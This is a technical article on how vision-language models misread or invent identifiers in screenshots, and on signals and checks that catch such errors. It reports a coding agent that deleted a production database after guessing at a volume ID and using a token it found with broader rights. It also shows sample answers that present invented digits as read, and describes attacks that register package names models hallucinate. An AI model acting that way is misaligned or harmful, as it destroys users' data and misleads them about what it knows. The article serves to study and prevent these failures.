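Rounding matters for any service with long numeric IDs. X, formerly Twitter, uses 64-bit IDs and tells developers to always keep them as strings. Its API sends each ID both as a number, `id`, and as a string, `id_str`. According to X's *So what is Snowflake?*, a mismatch between the two means that the developer's software has altered the number. Twitter's *List IDs become 64 bit integers early 2014* warns that an altered ID can belong to a different item, so the first lookup may still succeed.

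A program that extracts IDs from screenshots should therefore define them as strings in its JSON schema, even if they contain only digits. This also preserves leading zeros. JavaScript prints at most 17 significant digits, so a rounded 18-digit ID always ends in at least one zero and a rounded 19-digit ID in at least two. About one in ten intact IDs also ends in a zero, so a final zero suggests rounding but doesn't prove it. UUIDs are safe because software treats their hyphens as text, but a spreadsheet may interpret a short commit hash such as `1234e56` as a number in scientific notation.

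### How to score a warning signal

Checking an answer against the picture requires a person who can read the picture, so an automated system needs some other sign that the model is guessing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares several such signals on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Most of the methods turn a signal into a confidence score, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold.

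The models answered questions from four benchmarks:

- OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions on many kinds of printed and photographed text.
- SEED-Bench-2-Plus has 2,277 questions on charts, maps and web pages. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options to make it harder.
- HierText consists of photographs and documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 1,612 questions and people checked them.
- EgoTextVQA contributed 4,848 questions about text in videos filmed while driving.

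The researchers used 60% of each benchmark for training, 20% for choosing thresholds and 20% for the final test. The web pages are the most like application screenshots, but none of the benchmarks tests random identifiers.

Abstention accuracy is the share of questions on which the system made the right decision, which means answering when the model's answer is right and abstaining when it is wrong. Effective reliability gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining, then averages over all questions. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model's answer to question $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Then

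$$\text{abstention accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_i y_i + (1-a_i)(1-y_i)\right]$$

$$\text{effective reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(2y_i-1)$$

Suppose a model reads 70 of 100 IDs correctly, and the system withholds 25 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The system then gives 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Its abstention accuracy is (65 + 20)/100 = 0.85, and its effective reliability is (65 − 10)/100 = 0.55. If it had given every answer, the scores would have been 0.70 and 0.40.

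The two scores always differ by the model's error rate, here 0.30, so they rank methods in the same order on the same set of answers. Effective reliability is also the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold set at 0.5. That threshold is too lenient for an ID that someone will use to delete a record.

In practice, Yao and colleagues let $y_i$ take values between 0 and 1, because some benchmarks give partial credit for nearly correct text. For an identifier, $y_i$ should be 1 only for an exact match.

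This table gives average abstention accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The model may answer "I don't know" | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| The model rates its answer from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| A VLM trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Probes on the model's internal states | 0.750 | 0.727 |

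For comparison, a system that always abstained would score roughly 0.52 to 0.56, since its abstention accuracy equals the model's error rate.

### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the model's own stated confidence. Yao and colleagues asked each model to rate from 1 to 5 how likely its answer was to be correct. Gemma's ratings gave a lower score than always abstaining would have, and Qwen's were only slightly better.

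The models were also told to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Qwen almost never did, although more than half of its answers were wrong.

Only one of the two training methods helped. Training a VLM to label each answer true or false worked best of the existing methods on Qwen. The other method, R-tuning, trained the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. It averaged 0.628 on Qwen and 0.539 on Gemma, excluding the video benchmark, and on some benchmarks it did worse than always abstaining.

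Both models are small and date from early 2025, and a current assistant may rate its own answers more accurately. But a high rating is a good reason to trust an identifier only if someone has checked how often that assistant's highly rated identifiers are correct.

### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the probability of each token in an answer. Yao and colleagues combined these probabilities into a score

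$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean, a kind of average that doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer.

A score averaged over tokens is useful for comparing sentences of different lengths but dangerous for identifiers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each digit of a UUID is one token, and that the model gives 31 digits a probability of 0.999 and one digit 0.5. The score is about 0.98, which looks safe, but the probability of the whole UUID is the product of the 32 values, about 0.48. For an identifier, a developer should use the product or the lowest value.

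Token probabilities can also show where a transcription is likely to be wrong. In *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, Kaltchenko (2025) tested this on GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned mathematical pages. He calculated the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. A character equally likely to be 8 or b has an entropy of 1 bit, and one equally likely to be any of sixteen values has 4 bits. He averaged the entropy over short runs of tokens and marked the runs with the highest averages. He reports that the vast majority of errors fell in the marked runs, but this was a proof of concept on a small set of pages.

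Kaltchenko's method would need two changes for identifiers. First, it should measure the entropy of each token separately. Kaltchenko settled on averaging over runs of ten tokens, and one doubtful digit among nine certain ones would hardly raise the average. Second, it would need more tokens from the API, which returned only the most probable ones. Kaltchenko grouped the rest together, which can make the entropy look lower than it is. With five tokens returned, a completely unreadable hexadecimal digit appears to have about 1.6 bits of entropy instead of 4, not much more than a choice between 8 and b. Kaltchenko asked for more tokens if the group held over 10% of the probability, which would help here.

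Even exact probabilities would show only what the model is likely to write. Once it has begun writing a sample UUID from a software manual, the remaining digits may have a high probability regardless of what the screenshot shows.

### Asking more than once

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Yao and colleagues took five answers from each model and measured how closely they matched the original, character by character. The method worked better on Gemma than on Qwen. It needs no training, but it needs a threshold and several extra requests.

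The answers can vary only if the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated answers should be the same, apart from changes caused by small numerical differences in the computation.

Agreement between repeated answers is informative only if the model doesn't favour one value when it guesses. If a digit is completely unreadable and the model picks evenly among sixteen values, five answers all agree once in 65,536 times. But if the model gives one value a probability of 95%, five answers agree on it about 77% of the time, although it is still right only one time in sixteen. Consistent answers can therefore come from the image or from the model's bias toward one value.

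Source Library, a project that digitises old books, found an extreme case in 2026. It gave pages in several scripts to Gemini models, three times each at temperature 0. For each of the three Hebrew pages, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced the same output in all three runs, but the project judged that almost none of that text was on the page. For one manuscript page, it wrote nearly 16,000 characters, mostly a repeated phrase about a great and hidden secret, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 600 for the same page.

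Source Library had no proofread transcripts, so it estimated the "≈ 0%" accuracy by judgement. Still, thousands of characters of repetition can't be a transcription of one page. Raising the temperature to 0.3 made all three runs differ on Hebrew, while the output for a set of Tibetan pages stayed the same. A little randomness may therefore expose an invention that goes unnoticed at temperature 0. The test isn't clean, because Flash also became less consistent on Hebrew.

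Source Library's preferred warning sign is one model writing far more text than another. This doesn't help detect an invented UUID, which has the right length, and it can also miss invented prose. When the project turned on reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output for the manuscript page fell from about 10,000 characters to about 1,000, and the project concluded that reasoning had fixed the problem. But the translations it printed don't match. Flash's text describes a silver disc engraved with divine names, while Pro's describes a pottery vessel, a copper seal and a piece of lead. At least one of the transcriptions must be badly wrong, though both look reasonable.

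### Changing the picture between attempts

A better way to repeat the question is to change the picture slightly each time. Moving it by a few pixels shifts the text against the grid of patches, so the encoder gets a different input although the characters are the same. An answer read from the picture should stay the same, while a guess from blurred text may change.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, turned this idea into a rule for when to release an answer:

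1. Make five versions of the picture: the original and four that are slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled.
2. Have the model transcribe each one with the same prompt and no randomness.
3. Discard any transcription too long for the space that the text occupies.
4. Release the most common transcription if at least three remain, enough of them agree exactly and the others don't differ too much. Otherwise abstain.

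They tested three models on photographs of single words and short pieces of text. For comparison, they used average token probability to decide which answers to release, setting the threshold to release about the same share. The table gives the average character error rate on IIIT5K, a set of 3,000 such pictures. The rate can exceed 100% because a model may write far more text than the picture contains.

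| Model | Every answer | Released by token probability | Released by agreement across views |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Both methods released between 89% and 96% of the answers. Changing the picture was clearly better than filtering by token probability for the two general-purpose models, and filtering didn't help Gemma at all. The difference was small for GLM-OCR, a model built for reading text.

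These results are less reassuring when every character must be correct. Of the LLaVA-Phi3 answers released under the rule, 76.7% were exactly right, compared with 13.2% of those withheld. Nearly a quarter of the released answers therefore contained an error, even though most were single words.

Gong and colleagues also count severe errors, which they define as answers with at least twice as many character errors as the true text has characters. For LLaVA-Phi3, these fell from 33.7 to 0.3 per thousand. An invented UUID of the right length can't have more errors than characters, so it would never count as a severe error.

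The strictest setting makes the most sense for identifiers. It requires all the remaining transcriptions to agree, while the default requires only half. At the strictest setting, the rule released 67.7% of LLaVA-Phi3's answers on IIIT5K and 90.5% of GLM-OCR's. Five versions took 4.5 times as long as one, and seven gave almost the same results as five.

Someone using a coding assistant can do something similar by hand with three crops of different sizes and margins. Starting a new conversation for each crop prevents the model from copying its earlier answer.

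### Asking another model

Two models that separately invent a random identifier will almost never invent the same one. Agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence that they read the text when it is a random identifier than when it is a sentence, because both models could fill a gap in a sentence with the same obvious word.

Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence about a single look-alike character. If shrinking has made a b look like an 8, both models may well read 8. They could also both copy the same sample value from software documentation or the prompt.

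Source Library's test shows that models can share an error. On its Hebrew pages, Gemini Pro without reasoning had a 45.4% agreement rate with Flash Lite but only 10.0% with Flash, and Pro and Lite had produced the long repetitive texts. A majority vote among the three would have favoured the two worst transcriptions. Models from different companies are probably a safer pair, although both still depend on the same picture.

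Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, built a quality check on agreement between models. It rests on the observation that correct transcriptions of a text resemble one another, while wrong ones differ in many ways. For tasks where every character matters, the method starts from the edit distance between two outputs, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The similarity of outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$ is

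$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(o_i, o_j)}{\max(|o_i|, |o_j|)}$$

The method then scales the similarities to add up to one and takes their entropy, which should be low when the models agree. But in the paper's worked example, similarities of 1.0, 0.86 and 1.0 give an entropy of 1.09, and the same formula gives a higher entropy, 1.10, for three identical outputs. Either the example or the formula must be wrong, so a developer would do better to use the edit distance directly.

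In the main test, people graded transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages, and the researchers checked how well two methods predicted the grades. In the first, a VLM judged each transcription against the page image. In the second, the same VLM transcribed the page itself, and the researchers measured how well the two texts agreed.

| Second model | F1 when it judges | F1 when it transcribes |
|---|---|---|
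| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 |

The second transcription worked better than judging with all three models. Its advantage was largest on flawed pages, and on the worst ones it scored 65 to 70, compared with 48 to 55 for judging. On nearly perfect pages, GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model did better as judges. This suggests asking a second model "what is the ID?" instead of "is this ID correct?". Asking it this way also keeps the first answer out of the prompt, where it might influence the second model. But an F1 of about 50 is still far from reliable.

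Zhang and colleagues also used disagreement to decide when to call a stronger model. On OCRBench, which has a maximum score of 1,000, single models averaged 852 and combinations of models averaged 902. Sending the 7.3% of inputs with the most disagreement to a stronger model raised the score only slightly further, to 907.

A program should compare identifiers exactly and list the positions where they differ. Two UUIDs that differ in one digit are 97% similar, but at least one of them is useless. If the program merges identifiers by voting on each character, it should mark the result as doubtful, because the vote can produce an identifier that none of the models gave.

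### Probes on internal states

All the signals so far come from the model's output. Yao and colleagues asked whether the model's internal values contain better evidence that an answer is wrong. They left the VLM unchanged and trained probes, small separate networks that use those values to predict whether the answer is correct.

Their most successful design uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for each token. It works in four steps:

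1. Run the VLM on a question and save the hidden states of the answer's tokens at every layer.
2. Average them over the answer, which gives one list of numbers for each layer.
3. Train a separate probe for each layer on answers already marked right or wrong.
4. Keep the five probes that do best on the validation data and let them vote on each new answer.

Another design measures how much each attention head draws on the visual tokens while the model writes its answer, and feeds the measurements from all layers to a single probe. Yao and colleagues also tried joining the values from all layers into one long input, which did worse on average. They compared the probes with eight existing methods, including two that use internal values without training a probe. Those two averaged between 0.515 and 0.586, hardly better than always abstaining.

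The paper's headline result is that voting on hidden states improves abstention accuracy by 7.6% over the best baseline and effective reliability by 33.8%. Its table shows smaller differences in abstention accuracy. The probes beat the best existing method by 2.8 percentage points on Qwen and 1.3 on Gemma, and they beat the trained judge by an average of 4.4 points across both models, or 6.3% in relative terms.

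Small differences in the table are also hard to trust because its figures are inconsistent. Subtracting effective reliability from abstention accuracy should give the same error rate for every method that used the same answers. For Gemma on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, this subtraction gives 52% for token probability but 44% for the probes, so the methods can't all have been tested on the same answers.

The probes still did better than the trained judge in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. They also take little compute, because they need only one pass through the model. Their lead was clearest on video, where their abstention accuracy on Qwen was 0.738, compared with 0.681 for the best existing method.

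A probe's performance depends heavily on its training data. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen's hidden-state probes on SEED-Bench-2-Plus and tested them on the other benchmarks, where the probes averaged 0.537, about the same as always abstaining. Training on the more varied OCRBench v2 raised the average to 0.668. Agreement among repeated answers transferred better overall, and the attention probes transferred best among the trained methods. Developers should therefore train probes for screenshots on screenshots.

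### Does the model register that it can't read?

To find out what the probes had learned, Yao and colleagues trained them on HierText and tested them on altered versions of it. They covered text with white boxes, added noise to the images, changed questions to ask about text that didn't exist, or began the model's answer with words such as "I'm not sure". The probes averaged 0.825 on these altered versions, usually better than on the original data.

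This suggests that the models register something about input they can't read, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Covering text presumably makes most answers wrong, so a probe that abstained nearly every time would score well. The version with "I'm not sure" tests how the model's internal values respond to words rather than to a blurred picture. And a probe trained on right and wrong answers may partly learn which kinds of question are difficult.

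Even if the signal is real, the model may not use it. A probe has its own trained weights, so it can detect a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes. Qwen's results suggest this happens, since probes could often identify its wrong answers, yet it almost never answered "I don't know" when the prompt allowed it.

On three of the four benchmarks, the probes did best in the model's middle layers and worse in the later ones, which may mean that some of the information fades before the model produces its answer. On OCRBench v2, however, the probes did almost as well in the later layers, so the signal was still present close to the output. To show that a model uses the signal, researchers would have to change it, for instance by activation patching, and see whether the model begins to abstain.

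Running a probe requires access to the model's internal values, which users of a commercial assistant don't have. A developer with an open model can run one, but would have to change this design for identifiers. It averages the hidden states over the whole answer, so if each digit is one token, a single misread digit contributes only about a thirtieth of the average. A probe that judged each token separately could identify the doubtful digit if its training data marked which characters were wrong.

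## Checking an identifier before it is used

Confidence scores and repeated readings estimate whether the model was guessing. A user can also test the identifier itself, and these tests work the same way whether the identifier came from an assistant, an OCR program or a colleague on the phone. The simplest tests require only the string and a few lines of code, while the strongest requires access to the system that issued the identifier.

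| Check | A random, well-formed value passes | A value with one wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Nearly always | Usually passes |
| Luhn check digit | 1 time in 10 | Always fails |
| IBAN check digits | About 1 time in 97 | Always fails |
| 32-bit checksum (CRC32) | About 1 time in 4.3 billion | Always fails |
| Lookup in the source system | Depends on how many items exist | Depends on how many items exist |

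### Format

A format check compares a value's length, alphabet and fixed characters with a pattern. For a version 4 UUID in lower case, the pattern is:

```
^[0-9a-f]{8}-[0-9a-f]{4}-4[0-9a-f]{3}-[89ab][0-9a-f]{3}-[0-9a-f]{12}$
```

Almost every invented UUID passes a format check, because models have learned the format. If a model filled all 32 places with random digits, the check would catch 63 inventions in 64, because the pattern fixes six bits. A UUID with one misread digit also passes, unless the error falls on the thirteenth or seventeenth digit. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no time and catches dropped characters and a letter O in place of a zero.

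Version 7 UUIDs, a newer kind, allow a better check because their first twelve digits record a time, in milliseconds since the start of 1970. A UUID generated at midnight UTC on 1 October 2026 begins `01a0f4c2-c400-7`. The first eight digits change only about once every 65 seconds, so if the screenshot shows the minute the record was created, a program can narrow those digits down to one or two possibilities. An invented value will almost certainly fail. The check doesn't cover the random digits at the end, and a mistake about the time zone will make a correct value fail.

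Format checks can also reject genuine values. GitHub's installation tokens, which let an app act on a repository, used to be 40 characters long. In *Notice about upcoming new format for GitHub App installation tokens*, GitHub (2026) announced that new tokens would have about 520 characters from 27 April, and warned developers against patterns such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`, which may not match them. In a follow-up notice, GitHub (2026) explained that the new tokens can be recognised by two dots after the prefix, which the old ones lack. If a value fails a format check, a developer who didn't write the format's specification should recheck it before concluding that the model made it up.

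### Check digits

Some identifiers include extra digits calculated from the others. The best-known method is the Luhn algorithm, which payment cards and the 15-digit serial numbers of mobile phones use. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

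For the made-up account number 50371848, the calculation is:

| Digit | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Counts as | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The total is 40, so the number passes. If a model misreads the 7 as a 1, the total drops to 34 and the number fails. Any single wrong digit makes the number fail, because at each place the ten digits contribute ten different amounts. An invented number passes one time in ten, because only one of the ten possible last digits gives a passing total.

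The Luhn check can miss a pair of misreadings between 3 and 8, which look alike in small type and differ by 5. If a model reads both of the 8s in 50371848 as 3s, it returns 50371343, which passes because its Luhn total is 30. Any two confusions of 3 and 8 in places that aren't doubled also go undetected. Two unrelated misreadings have about a one in nine chance of passing, but misreadings in one screenshot are often related because the digits share the same typeface and blur.

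International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger check, mod-97. The third and fourth characters are check digits. To test the common sample IBAN BE68 5390 0754 7034, a program moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. B becomes 11 and E becomes 14, so the result is

$$539007547034\;11\;14\;68$$

The IBAN is valid if dividing this number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1, as it does here. An invented value passes about one time in 97. The test catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. In a Belgian IBAN, it also catches the pair of 8s read as 3s. However, a program that stores the number as an ordinary JavaScript number will round it and may reject a correct IBAN.

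### GitHub's checksum

A longer checksum makes it very unlikely that an invented identifier will pass by chance. GitHub's classic access tokens are an example, although a token is a secret and doesn't name an item. (Anyone who finds one in a screenshot should revoke it instead of transcribing it.) Until 2021 these tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters and looked exactly like commit hashes. The new format, which became generally available that March, has a prefix for each type of token, such as `ghp_` for a personal access token (GitHub, *Authentication token format updates are generally available*, 2021).

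The last six characters of a GitHub token are a checksum. According to *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*, GitHub calculates a 32-bit value with CRC32, a standard method, and writes it in Base62, which uses digits and upper- and lowercase letters. The checksum covers the 30 random characters between the prefix and the checksum, according to the code of docs.rs' *keyhog-scanner 0.5.37*, a third-party tool that scans for leaked secrets. A program can therefore reject a fake token without contacting GitHub, which was the purpose of the design. npm, the JavaScript package registry, adopted the same scheme later in 2021, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format*.

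A 32-bit checksum has $2^{32}$ possible values, so a random one is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Six random Base62 characters are right only about once in 57 billion tries, because most combinations of six characters don't encode a 32-bit value. CRC32 also catches any error confined to four neighbouring characters. The long installation tokens of 2026 can't be checked this way, because they contain a signed block of data that, according to GitHub, an app can't validate and shouldn't try to.

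The identifiers that developers most often need have no built-in checksum. In a UUID, a program can check only the fixed bits. Git calculates a commit hash from the commit's contents, so a program needs the commit to check the hash. GitHub's repository IDs are plain numbers with no visible check digit. For example, the page for Vercel Labs' security tool *deepsec* gives its repository ID as 1225774688, and a program couldn't detect a wrong digit from the number alone.

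A check digit also loses its value if the model can keep trying. Suppose a program rejects an account number with the message "invalid check digit" and asks the model to read the picture again. If the model is guessing, it will produce a number that passes the Luhn check after ten attempts on average, and the program will accept it. The program should stop asking after one or two failures.

### Looking the value up

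The strongest check is to ask the system that issued the identifier for the record and compare that record with the screenshot. For a commit, `git show --no-patch 3f9c2ab` prints the author, date and message. (The similar-looking `git rev-parse --verify` isn't enough, because it accepts any string of 40 hexadecimal digits, whether or not the commit exists.)

The lookup must not change anything. Trying the real action is a bad test because it does damage if the wrong ID happens to exist. A read-only credential is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to "only look". GitHub's interface for listing deployments is an example of a suitable lookup. According to its documentation, it needs only read permission, or no login for public repositories, and can filter by commit hash and by environment, such as production or staging.

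A careful lookup has four steps:

1. Write down other facts from the screenshot, such as the customer's name, the amount and the time.
2. Fetch the record with a read-only credential.
3. Compare the facts, in code where possible.
4. Pass the ID from the fetched record to the next program directly, so that the model doesn't have to copy it again.

The order of the first two matters because an assistant that has already seen the record may report the same name from a picture too blurred to read, for the same reason that a number in the question can sway a model's count of objects.

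"Not found" doesn't prove that the model invented the ID. The record may no longer exist, or the user may have searched staging for something that exists only in production. GitHub also returns "not found" when a private repository exists but the caller doesn't have permission to see it. One item can also have different IDs in different systems. For example, ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists one small repository under the catalogue's own ID, 265868080, and gives another number, 842061070, in a field misleadingly named "uuid". The second number is apparently GitHub's ID. Someone who copied the first number correctly and looked it up on GitHub would find nothing or a different repository.

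### When a wrong value finds a record

Finding a record is good evidence that an identifier is correct only if looking up a wrong value would probably return nothing. The chance $d$ that a randomly invented value belongs to a live item is the number of live items divided by the number of possible values.

| Identifier | Live items | Possible values | Chance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 UUID | 1 billion | $5.3 \times 10^{36}$ | about 2 in $10^{28}$ |
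| Commit hash, first 7 digits | 100,000 objects | 268 million | 0.04% |
| Commit hash, first 7 digits | 10 million objects | 268 million | 3.7% |
| Six-digit order number | 810,000 | 900,000 | 90% |

The figures for commits are slightly too high for a tool that accepts only commits, because Git gives files and folders hashes too.

How much a successful lookup should reassure the user follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $q$ be the chance that the ID was wrong before the lookup, and $m$ the chance that a wrong record would match the other facts in the screenshot. If the right ID always finds a matching record, then after a match

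$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{q\,d\,m}{q\,d\,m + (1-q)}$$

If an ID has a 30% chance of being wrong and the user checks only whether a record exists ($m = 1$), finding one lowers the chance of error to about 1 in 6,300 for the seven-digit commit prefix among 100,000 objects. For the order number, the chance falls only to 28%, so the lookup is almost no help. If the user also compares the customer's name, and one wrong record in a thousand would match it, the chance of error for the order number falls to about 1 in 2,600.

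Services often issue order numbers in sequence, so if the model misreads the last digit, the wrong order probably dates from the same day and may come from the same shop. A matching date is therefore weak evidence that the model read the number correctly, and a matching name or amount is much stronger evidence.

GitHub's repository IDs seem to be of this dangerous kind. The ecosyste.ms catalogue lists the ID 518479020 for a repository last updated in July 2022 and 842061070 for one last updated in August 2024. *deepsec* had the ID 1225774688 in July 2026. Three numbers don't prove that GitHub issues IDs in order, let alone without gaps. But if it does both, a made-up nine-digit ID probably once belonged to a real repository, and may still lead to a public one.

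*The account number your LLM could not actually copy* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that a corrupted ID can pass a pattern check and reach a real record unnoticed. This is a danger with account numbers when many of the possible numbers are in use, but a random UUID with a wrong digit will practically never match a record. The post reports roughly 48 errors per run when a model handled raw UUIDs and about 6 when small whole numbers replaced them. It is a personal blog, so these figures are better taken as an illustration than as a measurement. Even if they are accurate, they don't settle which method is safer. If a program labels twenty records from 1 to 20, any wrong label in that range picks a real record, and six actions on the wrong customer could easily do more harm than 48 failed lookups.

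The formula also assumes that a wrong value is random. That assumption fails when the model copies a real ID from the row above, or substitutes test data as in Johnson's complaint. Those values exist, so $d$ is 1 and even a UUID gives no protection. This is the main reason to compare the record with the screenshot every time, however sparse the identifiers are.

Names that anyone can register are worse, because an attacker can register one that a model has invented. Models asked about programming sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and they repeat some of the same names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 questions and recorded the package names they invented. Lanyado published a harmless package under one of those names, `huggingface-cli`, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated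 copying by mirror sites may account for some of those, but by then a lookup would have found the package and made the invented name look correct. An attacker can't register a chosen UUID in this way if the service generates its UUIDs at random.

### Agents that acted on an ID nobody had checked

In one story from early 2026, a coding agent invented a GitHub repository ID and used it in a deployment. The story is unconfirmed, since repeated searches have found no first-hand account, but it is plausible. If a hosting service accepts a bare repository number and the invented number matches someone's public repository, the deployment could succeed and put a stranger's code on the user's site. GitHub's deployment listing avoids this because it requires the repository's owner and name, where a person would notice a mistake more easily than in a ten-digit number.

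The best-known case of an agent acting on an unchecked ID involved a real ID, not an invented one. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was working in the staging environment when it hit a credential problem and decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The volume's backups were stored in the same place and were deleted too. Crane at first reported losing three months of reservations, but later confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

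When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume ID. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but what happened to the volume supports the claim that it hadn't checked. A check that the volume existed would have passed, so the agent needed to find out what else used the volume before deleting it. It was able to delete the volume because it had found a token created for managing web domains, and Railway let that token delete volumes too.

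First-hand accounts of invented identifiers mostly concern text, where the damage is smaller. maju-tech's *OpenClaw to Hermes Migration (12/13)* (2026), part of a blog series on moving between two AI agent systems, describes two invented issue numbers, #110 and #109, that stayed in a draft because nobody had opened the links. The remedy was to open each link once and log the source repository before publishing. GitHub numbers the issues and pull requests in each repository from 1 upwards, so #109 exists in any busy project, and the writer also has to check that the page is about the right subject.

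Callahan reports in Forkast that an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, reached 237 repositories in January 2026 through instructions that AI had written for coding agents. Callahan attributes the finding to the security company Aikido, and also describes HalluSquatting, an attack published in July in which an attacker repeatedly asks an assistant for a popular plugin and records the false name it gives. Researchers found that assistants repeat such names consistently enough for attackers to exploit them.

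Like the existence of a record, the success of an action does not show that the identifier was the right one. In *The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent*, El Bruno (2026) describes spending a morning on a deployment that had reported no errors. The service was running and reachable, but when he asked the program who it was, it said it was ChatGPT instead of giving the name in his source code. He had deployed from the wrong Git revision. This was a human mistake and involved no invented hash, but an agent that used a wrong hash that happened to exist would have seen the same success status. If a program reports the commit it was built from, the user can easily find this error by comparing that hash with the intended one after every deployment.

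## What to answer when some or all of the value is unreadable

Much of this checking is necessary because a complete UUID looks the same whether the assistant read all of it or none of it. In a reliable answer, the assistant states which characters it read, which it couldn't read, and how to get the rest. The examples below all use a fictional request ID, `c47e09b2-5d1f-4a83-9be6-20f8d7136ca5`, shown in a screenshot of an error page.

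### Every digit is clear

> The request ID is `c47e09b2-5d1f-4a83-9be6-20f8d7136ca5`. It's on the "Request ID" line under the error message, and all 32 digits are legible.

Naming the line helps the user notice if the assistant took an ID from the wrong place. If the next step is to delete or change something, the assistant should also offer a read-only lookup first.

A poor answer gives the same value and adds "I can misread text in images, so please double-check." If the assistant attaches this warning to every ID, it appears as often with right values as with wrong ones, so it doesn't help the user decide which to check. The warning is true, and Anthropic's vision guide similarly advises developers against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision.

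### A few digits are doubtful

> `c47e09?2-5d1f-4a83-9be6-20f?d7136ca5`
>
> I can read 30 of the 32 digits. Each digit marked `?` is either b or 8, which leaves four possible IDs. I can look up all four in the request log without changing anything, or you can send me a crop of that line from the original screenshot.

The question mark works well here because it isn't a hexadecimal digit. A format check will reject the marked value, so a program can't use it as a complete ID. Identifying each doubtful digit by its neighbours is safer than giving its position, since the model might miscount.

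If the UUIDs are random, the three wrong candidates almost certainly don't belong to any record, so finding a record that matches the screenshot identifies both digits. If the lookup finds nothing, the log may be incomplete, or the assistant may have misread a digit that looked clear.

A poor answer would be:

> The request ID is `c47e0982-5d1f-4a83-9be6-20f8d7136ca5`. Some characters may be slightly off because of the image quality.

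The UUID has one wrong digit, an 8 where the screen shows b. The warning is accurate but doesn't identify that digit, and more than 450 other valid version 4 UUIDs differ from this one by a single digit. The answer that marks the unreadable digit leaves only four UUIDs to try.

### Most digits are illegible

> I can read only the first group, `c47e09b2`. The rest is too blurred to narrow down. The page shows the request failed at 14:32, so I can search the server log around that time for IDs that begin with `c47e09b2`. If you still have the page open, copying the ID as text would be quicker.

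This answer leaves out the 4 that starts the third group of every version 4 UUID. The assistant would be inferring that digit from the format, and the service might use another UUID version.

Compare it with this one:

> The image is a little blurry, but the ID appears to be `c47e09b2-6a3d-4f17-8c52-e91b0d74a638`. Please verify it before use.

"A little blurry" suggests one or two misread characters, but the assistant invented everything after the first hyphen. A user who checks only the beginning will find that it matches. Anyone who then copies the ID into a ticket will probably leave out the warning, and the next reader will see an ordinary UUID.

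### No image arrived

> You mentioned a screenshot, but I haven't received an image, so I can't tell you the request ID. Could you attach it again or paste the ID as text? If you know roughly when the request failed, I can search the server log instead.

The worst answer here is a complete value, such as `550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000`, the sample UUID from software documentation. "The screenshot is too unclear to read" is better but still wrong, because it would lead the user to make a sharper picture, which might also fail to arrive.

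### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. As of June, its account of honesty includes calibration, the part most relevant here. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and shouldn't convey more or less confidence than it has. Giving 24 invented digits for a blurry value conveys too much confidence, and routinely adding a warning to a clear value conveys too little.

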